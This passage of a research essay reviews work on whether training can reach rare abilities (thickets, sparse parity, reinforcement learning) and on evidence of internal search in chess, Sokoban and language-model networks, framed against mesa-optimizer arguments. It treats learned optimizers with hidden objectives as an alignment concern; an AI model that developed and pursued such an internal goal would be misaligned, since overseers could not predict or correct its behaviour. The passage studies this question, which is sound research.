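Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then removed parts of the method to see which ones it needed. Changing the weights in a single block of layers produced much of the improvement. They then left all the weights unchanged and instead added random numbers to the scores that a language model computes for every token in its vocabulary before picking one. Each version of the model had its own random number for each token, which stayed the same throughout an answer and for every question, so one version might slightly favour "therefore" and another might slightly avoid it. The researchers evaluated these versions, kept the best 50 and took a vote, as Gan and Isola had done.

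This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems from 63.3% to 81.3%. Random changes to all the weights gave 74.7% with the same number of guesses, and 80.7% with five times as many. Dufour and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the methods in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Their method was significantly better in three of the others and significantly worse in three.

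Even voting among several answers sampled from the unchanged model reached 77.7% on the mathematics problems. Weaker models benefited more from the selection step because most of their unselected answers were wrong. Some of the gains also did not reflect greater skill. In classifying chemical reactions, one small model improved mainly by giving the most common answer more often, and it still did worse than a program that always gives that answer.

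These results weaken the argument that the size of the gains implies a neighbourhood full of experts in weight space, because the frozen model produced similar gains with its weights unchanged. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not show the neighbourhood is empty, and their language experiments used models of no more than 7 billion parameters.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested individual networks, without voting, in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They ran the random search on 18 models, with 300 changes at several noise levels. For each model, they selected the 20 networks with the best scores and tested them on new questions. On GSM8K, at least one selected network still beat the original for 12 of the 18 models. On average, only 20% of the selected networks did, so most had scored well by luck. Random changes that help exist near many models,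 and voting cannot account for them, although they may still work by shifting the output scores.

The search was less successful on nine other behaviours, such as answering in a given language or applying a letter cipher. Gröger and colleagues could produce these by adding a trained vector to each layer's signals, using the same vectors for every input. They measured how far they could rescale or rotate the vectors before losing half of the effect. Random search found an improved network in 17% of the quarter of cases that tolerated the most change, and in none of the quarter that tolerated the least.

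### What is nearby depends on the training so far

The same researchers also tried to make a model with 7 billion parameters write in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai, at different points in its pretraining. The added vectors worked for 7 or 8 of the scripts after 9 billion tokens of training, and for 38 to 41 after 105 billion. A more flexible kind of fine-tuning could already produce at least 40 scripts at the earlier point, so the model was able to learn them then, and further pretraining made a much simpler change sufficient.

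The weight space was the same size at both points, and the same fraction of its settings produced models that write Thai. A property's rarity in the whole space is therefore poor evidence of how rare it is near the point that training has reached, where it can be either rarer or more common. Nearly all settings of a language model's weights produce gibberish, but small random changes to a well-trained model seldom do. Networks that solve school mathematics problems are extremely rare overall, yet 300 random changes were enough to find improved ones near most of the models that Gröger and colleagues tested.

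Using the search-space argument to claim that further training is unlikely to give a model some new property requires the second kind of rarity, measured around that model. This rarity will vary with the property. A small random change to the weights may be enough to produce a different answer format, while an ability that pretraining did nothing to prepare for may be as hard to hit by chance as it was before pretraining. The thicket experiments measured task scores, so they don't estimate how rare internal search or particular goals are near a trained model.

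As gradient descent updates the weights, it also changes which networks are nearby, so a solution that was very far from the starting weights can be close to the current ones.

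## How gradient descent finds rare solutions, and when it cannot

At each step, gradient descent uses the slope of the loss for every weight. Comparing it with random steps of the same length gives an idea of how much this information is worth. Half of all very small random steps lower the loss, however many weights the network has, but they don't lower it by much. In d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient has a typical size of about

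√(2 ÷ (πd))

With a billion weights, someone who takes random steps, and goes the opposite way whenever a step would raise the loss, makes about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ (1/40,000) of the progress of gradient descent per step. This assumes the steps are short enough that the loss is close to a straight slope. Where the loss curves, random steps also have to be shorter, because nearly all of their movement is perpendicular to the gradient, and their disadvantage can grow to a factor of roughly the number of weights. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all the weights and takes a few times as much computation as the loss.

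For the small language model that Scherlis and Belrose examined, the slow method might be 31 million times slower than gradient descent, but guess and check would be slower by a vastly larger factor. Most of gradient descent's advantage over guessing comes from keeping small improvements and building on them, which evolution also does without computing slopes. Random search near pretrained weights likewise starts from progress that gradient descent has already made.

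Gradient descent can find a rare solution only if the loss falls along the way to it. If no nearby setting of the weights is detectably better than the current one, the slope of the loss gives no useful direction.

### A task with no partial credit

Suppose three of 50 switches control a light bulb, and flipping any one of the three changes whether the bulb is on. A learner sees random settings of all 50 switches, along with the state of the bulb for each setting, and has to work out which of the 50 × 49 × 48 ÷ 6 = 19,600 possible triples controls it. This problem is called sparse parity, and Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023) introduce it with the same example in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*.

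If each switch is written as a bit with the value +1 or −1, the label is the product of the three relevant bits. Suppose these are bits 1, 2 and 3, and the learner guesses bits 1, 2 and 4. The guess gives the right label exactly when bits 3 and 4 are equal, which happens half the time. A guess with two correct bits therefore scores 50%, the same as a guess with none. The lock described earlier had a dial that counted correct switches, but here accuracy stays at 50% until all three bits are right.

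The learner needs few examples. Each one rules out about half of the remaining wrong triples, so 30 nearly always leave only the correct one. Finding it is the hard part. A computer can easily test 19,600 triples, but with 20 relevant bits out of 1,000 there are about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ candidates.

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in which neural networks solved this task with ordinary training. A network seems to face a worse problem because it has no built-in information that the answer is a parity or that only a few bits matter. The paper notes that the chance of random weights giving even a modest correlation with the right parity shrinks exponentially with the number of input bits.

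### The signal in the gradient

A wrong guess about which bits are relevant does no better than chance, but the gradient for a unit that responds to all the bits can still help identify them. This example uses four relevant bits out of 51, because the calculation is simplest when the number of relevant bits is even. It starts with a single ReLU unit whose weights are all 1, and the loss is minus the average of the label times the unit's output.

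1. The unit adds up the bits, so it is active when most of them are +1.
2. The slope of the loss for the weight on bit i is minus the average of (label × bit i), where inputs that leave the unit inactive count as zero.
3. If bit i is relevant, it appears twice in (label × bit i) and cancels, since its square is 1. That leaves a product of three bits.
4. If bit i is irrelevant, nothing cancels, and the result is a product of five bits.
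5. Whether most of the bits are +1 correlates slightly with both kinds of product, but more strongly with the shorter one. The slopes have a size of about 0.00115 for relevant bits and 0.00007 for irrelevant ones.

So the gradient is about 16 times as large for the four weights that matter. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap, after Fourier analysis, which breaks functions of bits into such products.

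The signal is weak, so it takes many examples to detect. With a million examples, the random error in each slope is about 0.0007, more than half the size of the signal. With 16 million, it is about 0.00018, and the four relevant weights stand out. In general, the number of examples needed grows roughly as nᵏ⁻¹ for k relevant bits out of n. Gradient descent avoids the much larger search through settings of the weights, but a program written for this task could use less computation by testing all 249,900 ways to choose four bits out of 51.

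Barak and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can learn a parity over an even number of bits this way, starting from weights with random signs and using batches so large that the right bits emerge in a single step. If the number of relevant bits is odd, as with three, the products in steps 3 and 4 have an even number of bits, so their correlation with the majority is exactly zero. The units then need biases to break the symmetry. The proof doesn't cover small batches, although training also worked with one example per step.

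### Luck or hidden progress

Barak and colleagues tested 15 kinds of network on tasks with 10, 20 or 30 bits, of which two, three or four were relevant. They also varied the batch size, the loss and the distribution of the starting weights. Every combination had at least one step size at which a fifth or more of the runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps.

In most of these networks, accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose quickly. One would expect this pattern if SGD searched at random until it found the answer, so the researchers looked for other signs of random search.

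If every step were an independent random guess, about 0.7% of runs would finish in under a hundredth of the median time, or about 7,000 in a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none finished far ahead of the median. When they repeated training from the same starting weights with different random examples, the finishing times were similar, so those times depended mostly on the starting weights.

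Training time stopped improving at large widths, in experiments with up to three million units, which is further evidence that the units were not guessing independently. If they were, a network with a thousand times as many units would search a thousand times as fast. The weights also changed steadily during the flat part of the loss curve. The loss fell only after the weights on the relevant bits had grown larger than all the others. For a simplified network, Barak and colleagues prove that the error is at least 49% for almost all of training.

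The number of steps SGD needed grew roughly as n to the power of a small constant times k. A blind search through the weights would take time exponential in n, regardless of k. SGD's scaling held only for small tasks, and the exponent grew with n. The researchers suspect that the weights drift away from their starting point before SGD has seen enough examples to identify the right bits.

Luck plays a larger part when data are scarce. Barak's main experiments used fresh examples at every step, while Edelman and colleagues trained on small fixed sets and found that a wider network could succeed with fewer examples. They explain that some units happen to start with weights from which training can identify the relevant bits using less data, and a wider network is more likely to contain a few of these units. In this setting, width does act as a parallel search, although gradient descent still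 has to train the lucky units.

### When the search-space argument is right

Every slope that gradient descent uses is an average over examples, which a finite batch only approximates. In 1998, Michael Kearns analysed statistical query algorithms, which are learning algorithms that receive only approximate averages. Different parity functions are uncorrelated, so an average with an error of up to τ can distinguish only about 1/τ² of them from random labels. A learner therefore needs enough averages to cover all the candidate parities.

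Edelman and colleagues state the resulting limit for SGD in terms of the number of weights r, the number of steps T, the error τ in each slope, and the chance of success δ. If

r × T ÷ (τ² × δ) ≤ ½ × the number of candidate subsets

then there is at least one subset for which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the first T steps are statistically independent of the right answer.

Suppose a network has a billion weights (r) and trains for a million steps (T), with each slope measured to within 0.001 (τ), which takes on the order of a million examples per step. Then r × T ÷ τ² is 10²¹. For three bits out of 50, half the number of candidates is 9,800, so this limit does not rule out learning. For 20 bits out of 1,000, half the number of candidates is 1.7 × 10⁴¹, so for the hardest subset the chance of learning anything is below 1 in 10²⁰.

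A small network can solve this problem, since a single layer of 21 ReLU units can compute a parity of 20 bits. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, can also find the relevant bits easily. If the labels contain no errors, each example is a linear equation about which bits matter, and the method needs little more than 1,000 examples and about a billion operations. Gradient descent fails because the averages it uses contain almost no information about which bits matter. The size of the space isn't the obstacle, since Gaussian elimination works even if any number of the 1,000 bits may be relevant, which raises the number of candidates to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

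The statistical-query bound allows worst-case errors in the slopes and guarantees only that some parity is hard to learn. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, removed both limitations for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, normally distributed starting weights and random noise at each step. They prove that for any particular parity over enough bits, the slopes are exponentially small in the number of relevant bits, so the noise dominates and training is close to a random walk. The constants are loose, and the guarantee covers only parities over many hundreds of bits, although standard training fails on much smaller ones in practice.

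The choice of network could in principle get around this. Shoshani and Shamir point out that SGD can learn any parity with an architecture and starting weights contrived to make training carry out Gaussian elimination. This needs very precise gradients. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that, with a small amount of noise, gradient descent cannot learn general parities in a reasonable number of steps on any network of practical size.

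A search-space argument can therefore succeed if its proponent shows that partial solutions do not detectably lower the loss. The Ingenia theorem would have needed to show this for human behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues' concern about reachability has the right form. They worry that the parts of a mesa-optimizer might improve performance only once most are in place. But this is a conjecture about the loss near such networks, and nobody can settle it by counting them.

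### Adding intermediate steps

Whether partial solutions lower the loss also depends on the training data. A parity of 20 bits can be computed in 19 steps, each taking the parity of two values. If the data include the intermediate results, the learner can find one pair at a time. With 1,000 input bits there are about half a million pairs at each step, so even a blind search would need fewer than 10 million tests in total, instead of 3.4 × 10⁴¹. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) illustrates this with four relevant bits out of eight, arranged as a tree. Two pairs of bits each give an intermediate result, and the product of those results is the answer.

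A language model usually writes its intermediate results as a chain of thought before its answer, but it may not always need to write them out. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for sparse parities in a simplified one-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models. The transformer first learns a parity from examples with every step written out, then keeps the ability as the trainer removes the steps one by one, until it computes the parity directly. Learning a sparse parity from inputs and final answers alone is computationally hard.

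Networks that compute the parity directly are equally rare under both kinds of training. Training with worked examples reaches one of them because each stage is a small change from the one before. In related experiments, however, Tsilivis and colleagues trained transformers to track the state of a simple machine, such as a counter, and found that accuracy on inputs from a different distribution fell as they removed the steps. They suggest that training had found shortcuts instead of the full procedure.

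Starting with easier problems also helps, but may not be enough. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) describes training on parities that grew over 20 phases. A model that could use one more intermediate token in each phase stayed almost perfect throughout. A model trained on the same schedule without intermediate tokens got steadily worse as the parities grew.

### Sudden abilities in language models

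The flat curves in sparse parity resemble the emergent abilities that Jason Wei and colleagues described in 2022, which were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps were artefacts of all-or-nothing scoring, which can make steady improvement look sudden. For example, a model that gets each token right 80% of the time gets a whole ten-token answer right 11% of the time. At 95% per token, it gets the whole answer right 60% of the time.

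That debate usually relied on one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that generalized well and one that generalized badly.

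When training runs cluster into successes and failures, a gradual change in the chance of success can suddenly change the most common outcome. Suppose a run's chance of success is 30%, 45%, 60% and 75% at four increasing model sizes. The most common outcome flips from failure to success between the second and third sizes, although the chance has risen by only 15 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues saw this pattern in their addition models, where the most common accuracy jumped while the average rose more smoothly. The clusters remained when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain them. There was also a real minimum size, since single-layer models never generalized to longer numbers, however wide they were.

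Training large language models from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues randomized the top layers of pretrained Qwen2.5 models and trained them further. They used 80 random seeds and a mix of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When 5% of the data came from MMLU, most of the models with 0.5 billion parameters scored near zero. At 10%, their scores formed two clusters, one near zero and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Above 20%, all the models were in the upper cluster. Models with 1.5 billion parameters were already in the upper cluster at 10%. Much of this jump came from learning to answer in the multiple-choice format, so it is weaker evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

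Given these results, a single failed run is poor evidence that training cannot find an ability. A model of the same size might succeed with another seed, and more data or a larger model can raise the chance of success. A run can also improve suddenly partway through, including in reinforcement learning, the setting for the most recent version of the search-space argument.

### Solutions that the model never samples

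Developers often train language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several answers to each problem, the program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. According to the current version of the argument, this kind of reinforcement learning cannot teach a model to solve a problem it never solves, because there is no correct answer to reward.

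The concern is partly justified. GRPO compares the reward for each answer with the average for the same problem. If every answer to a problem fails, all the rewards are equal and the gradient is zero. A typical step might use 768 answers. The first success would then take about 1,300 steps on average if one answer in a million is correct, and 1.3 billion steps if one in 10¹² is correct.

When successes are merely uncommon, reinforcement learning can amplify them quickly. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to compute the parity of all 50 bits of an input. A quarter of the training examples showed the running result after each bit, and the rest gave only the final answer. After about 10 million examples, the models' most likely response was still short and was right half the time. But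 when the researchers sampled responses at random, a quarter contained the full working and were correct.

Rewarding correct answers changes this balance. The long responses are always right and the short ones are right half the time, so if the model trains only on its correct answers, the odds of a long response double in every round. They go from 1:3 to 2:3 to 4:3, so after two rounds most responses are long. In the experiments, accuracy rose to 100% after very little reinforcement learning. About 20 doublings would be enough even if only one example in a million had included the working, but if none had, the odds would start at zero and doubling would not raise them.

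In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues present evidence that reinforcement learning achieved only such amplification in the models they tested. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

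In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. The model had become more reliable on some problems and stopped solving others even with 256 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' results. When researchers read the working for the hardest school mathematics problems that the models could solve, they found at least one valid solution from the base model for 24 of 25. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, did enable models to solve new problems.

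Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, looked for a case where the base model essentially never succeeded. They wrote puzzles in a programming language they had invented, based on an old computer game about sorting robots. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Since all 12,800 attempts failed, its average success rate was probably below about 1 in 4,000. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only programs that passed every test, made no progress.

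The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of tests that a program passed. The programs improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, and hardly any were complete solutions. But when the researchers switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model had enough successes to learn from. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps and then rose sharply, and the final model solved the whole family of puzzles. In separate tasks that involved simulating bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found that skills carried over to harder versions and to some new combinations, but poorly to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

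Revealing part of the answer can also provide a signal. If a solution has n steps and the model gets each right with probability p, it succeeds with probability pⁿ. For 16 steps at 50% each, that is 1 in 65,536. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) start by showing the model nearly all of a correct solution, so it only has to supply the end. They hide more as the model improves, so it faces n searches that each succeed with probability of about p, instead of one that succeeds with probability pⁿ.

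One test of revealing partial solutions used a 16-step chain of parities, 1,024 training examples and a model with 1 billion parameters. Training on the examples followed by ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model only the format of the answer. Revealing partial solutions taught it the task in under 700 iterations. The method also helped base models with mathematics problems, but not models whose earlier training had already covered most of the problem types. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports similar gains from a teacher's guidance on problems at the edge of a model's ability. Reinforcement learning after this guidance raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for models from three families.

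These replies are mostly compatible with what Yue and colleagues measured. Each successful method used partial credit, partial solutions or a teacher to add information that a plain right-or-wrong reward lacks. The argument is correct about a model that never succeeds and gets no credit for coming close. Developers can often provide that credit, although it is harder to define for a mathematical proof than for a program with many tests.

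Developers can also make the search much larger. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds, 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail, but a million attempts will produce about ten solutions, which developers could then use for training. A few hundred failures are therefore weak evidence about what a larger search would find.

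## Internal search in trained networks

A network that searches for its answers and one that applies many rules of thumb can behave identically in training. On the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger said the two may still behave very differently in new situations, so it matters which kind training produces. People first approached the question by reasoning about what gradient descent would favour, and researchers have since looked inside trained networks.

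### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a mesa-optimizer is a compressed policy (a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation). Chess has far too many positions for a network to store a good move for each, but a single strategy, tree search guided by rules of thumb, works in all of them. As in their maze example, a simplicity bias should therefore tend to favour a network that searches.

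They also give a simple model of when search pays off. They measure optimization in bits, with one bit for each time a process halves the set of options. Training has P bits to spend, and the environment has N situations that each need a completely different policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search in any situation costs f(x) bits, and training spreads the rest over the N situations. The total for each situation is

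(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

Suppose P is 10,000 bits and a 20-bit search takes 2,000 bits to build. With 10 situations, a network without search gets 1,000 bits per situation and one with search gets 800 + 20 = 820. With 1,000 situations, the network without search gets 10 and the one with search gets 8 + 20 = 28. Search gives more bits per situation whenever N is greater than f(x) ÷ x, which is 100 here, as long as training can supply the f(x) bits needed to build it.

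Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. The advantage it gives to search depends largely on the assumption that every situation needs its own policy. A rule such as "keep the king safe" helps in a huge number of chess positions, and the more such rules there are, the smaller the advantage of search.

### The cost of searching

A common objection is that the compression argument uses the wrong measure of simplicity. The shortest program for a task is often a search, because it only has to define a solution and try every option, but such programs can be very slow. A few lines of code can sort a list by trying every order, but 20 items have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. A network has a fixed number of layers in which to produce its output, and any computation used to compare options is unavailable for better rules of thumb. The number of weights is also fixed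 in advance, so training doesn't directly reward a shorter description. According to this objection, training will usually produce direct mappings from situations to actions.

Hubinger and colleagues accept some of this. They expect a penalty on running time to make mesa-optimizers less likely. They note that engineers often spend far more computation on training a model than on running it, which favours doing the work during training. They also point out that evolution selects DNA and so has to specify the brain indirectly and compactly, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly. But they expect search to be more likely in networks that can store intermediate results from one step to the next, because these have more time to compute.

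The usual answer to the objection is that useful search doesn't have to try every option. Suppose a puzzle allows three moves at every step and takes 20 moves to solve. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sequences. Searching forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two meet reduces the number to try to about 2 × 3¹⁰, or 118,000. Rules of thumb can reduce it further by ruling out unpromising moves. Someone planning a long journey similarly narrows the options by choosing a flight before working out how to get to the airport. This kind of search uses the same rules of thumb that, according to the objection, gradient descent would find, so a network could contain both the rules and the search.

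This answer makes internal search more plausible but harder to recognize, because a procedure that never compares complete plans fits the definition of a mesa-optimizer less clearly than one that lists plans and scores them.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that, to play chess well, a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, without the separate search program that the full engine uses. The network alone chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers and still has a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

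They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. Leela has a separate set of activations (the numbers passed between layers) for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could test the squares one at a time. They used a method called activation patching:

1. Run the network on a puzzle.
2. Run it on a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed, where the original solution no longer works as well.
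3. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered board.
4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

The square where the player's next piece would land after the opponent's reply mattered much more than its current contents could explain. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

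Jenner and colleagues also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from this later square back to the first move's landing square. Deleting that one connection reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Deleting the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input, to identify the player's next move after the opponent's reply. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random weights.

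These results show that Leela represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good. Patching a later square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, as we would expect if it were comparing the two. Cruz also found weak traces of moves up to the seventh in the sequence, counting both players' moves, but says the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

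Leela can also find a winning move by looking ahead but play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move each layer would select if the later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer selected the winning move but the final output did not. The look-ahead mechanism worked much as before in these puzzles, and a probe could still identify the later move with up to 79% accuracy.

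The final layers tended to favour safer moves, but 87.3% of these puzzles required a sacrifice. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of them. Leela also has an output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of the puzzles, this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move Leela chose. So Leela does not simply choose the move with the highest estimate, and look-ahead is only one of several influences on its choice. These results do not show that Leela is a mesa-optimizer that consistently selects moves by a single internal objective.

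### Plans in a box-pushing game

The best evidence of internal search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or a simulator for trying out moves. The network is recurrent, meaning it feeds its activations back into itself, and it does three rounds of computation before each move.

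Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. To look for plans, they trained probes to predict which way the agent would next push a box off each square. Drawn as arrows, the predictions mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent wait five steps at the start of a level, the routes became more accurate as it computed.

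They then tested whether the plans affected behaviour, using levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers changed its activations in the directions the probes had learned, to mark the long route as the plan. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent then walked the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Changes in random directions succeeded in at most 34% of attempts for walking and 32% for pushing.

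The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which it appears to abandon a blocked route or reassign boxes to different targets. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism that could do this in a network of the same design. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, which the researchers call path channels, a high number on a square means a box or the agent will leave that square in a certain direction. When the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

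By examining the weights, Taufeeque and colleagues worked out how the network builds its plans:

- It starts short path segments at the boxes, the agent and the targets.
- It extends them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
- Obstacles produce negative numbers, which travel back along a path and erase its last few steps so that another path can form.
- Where two segments conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

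The network searches from both ends and never lists complete plans. It generates candidate routes, eliminates some and selects one. Taufeeque and colleagues used their understanding of this mechanism to make a network trained on 10 by 10 boards solve a 40 by 40 level, by multiplying its path-extending weights by 1.4. They also found path-extending weights in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

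In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute before it committed to a push. Training encouraged this behaviour.

Sokoban also offers some evidence on reachability, the worry that search might not help until most of its parts are in place. Bush and colleagues examined copies of their network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only after its plan representations had become fairly accurate. Those representations must have helped in some other way while gradient descent was building them, perhaps because even a rough forecast of the next few pushes helps the network avoid mistakes.

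The network's plans aim at putting boxes on targets, and Bush and colleagues found that it also planned in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared. In that limited sense, it pursues the same end in different situations. But these situations are all versions of one game with the targets visible on the board, so the experiments do not show a stable objective that the network would pursue in a different environment.

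### Learning algorithms inside transformers

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues proposed in 2023 that transformers can do this by running a form of gradient descent internally. Suppose the prompt contains pairs of inputs and answers, (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the model has to predict the answer for a new input x. A simple learner would look for a weight w such that y = wx. If it starts at w = 0 and takes one gradient descent step of size η on half the squared error, its prediction becomes

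η × (sum of yᵢ × xᵢ) × x

With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, w becomes 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for an input of 3 is 6. A simplified attention layer can compute the same prediction. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input to measure how similar they are, then adds up the earlier answers weighted by those products. One layer can therefore perform one step of gradient descent, and a network with more layers can perform more steps.

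A network that does this has a sort of internal objective, because each step reduces the error on the examples in the prompt. But the objective lasts only as long as the prompt and involves no plans about the outside world. Jenner and colleagues describe this kind of learning as quite distinct from look-ahead. They also note that the studies of learned optimization they cite, including von Oswald's, used models trained specifically for research, on tasks that a single simple algorithm can solve.

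### Rhymes chosen before the line

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could choose a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the line. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses earlier. They asked it to continue a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". To find out when it chose that word, they used a second network that breaks the model's activations into features, each of which responds to a recognizable concept.

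*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers changed the line's ending by suppressing these features and adding one for "green", but this worked only at the line break. In a test on 25 poems, adding the feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some of the features.

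*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for this kind of planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to write a particular word later, and the same representation must shape the words leading up to that word. A simple test is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". A Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Removing features for words such as "accountant" made the larger model less likely to write "an". In rhyming couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom planned far ahead.

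A model can also represent an upcoming rhyme at the line break without using that representation. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes could detect the rhyme there in the largest models they tested from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They then replaced the activations at the line break with activations from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the lines switched to the new rhyme. The replacement had almost no effect in any other model, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Those models continued to rely on the activations at the last word of the first line.

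Jacopin tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in four open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and could not. In one model, adding a word's feature at the line break made that word the first of the next line in 703 of 720 attempts, but did not change the rhyme. Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem with a different rhyme. This produced the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

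Jacopin does not regard this as a refutation, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is far larger and Anthropic had better tools for finding features. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports some evidence of planning even in the smallest models it covers, although it is weaker there. Models also differ in the positions where they keep information about a rhyme, so a test at the line break could miss planning that depends on an earlier word.

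The strongest evidence shows that a language model can represent candidates for a word it has not yet written and compose a line that leads to one of them. Nobody has shown how Claude 3.5 Haiku selected "rabbit" over "habit", or whether it scored the two words. The aim of rhyming comes from the poem, and there is no sign that the model carries it over to other tasks.

### Why these cases give no rate

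The Sokoban network refutes the claim that internal search is too improbable for training to produce. Gradient descent found a procedure that builds, revises and chooses between routes, even though the weight settings that implement such a procedure must be an extremely small fraction of all possible settings. Taufeeque and colleagues found the path-extending weights in all five networks they checked.

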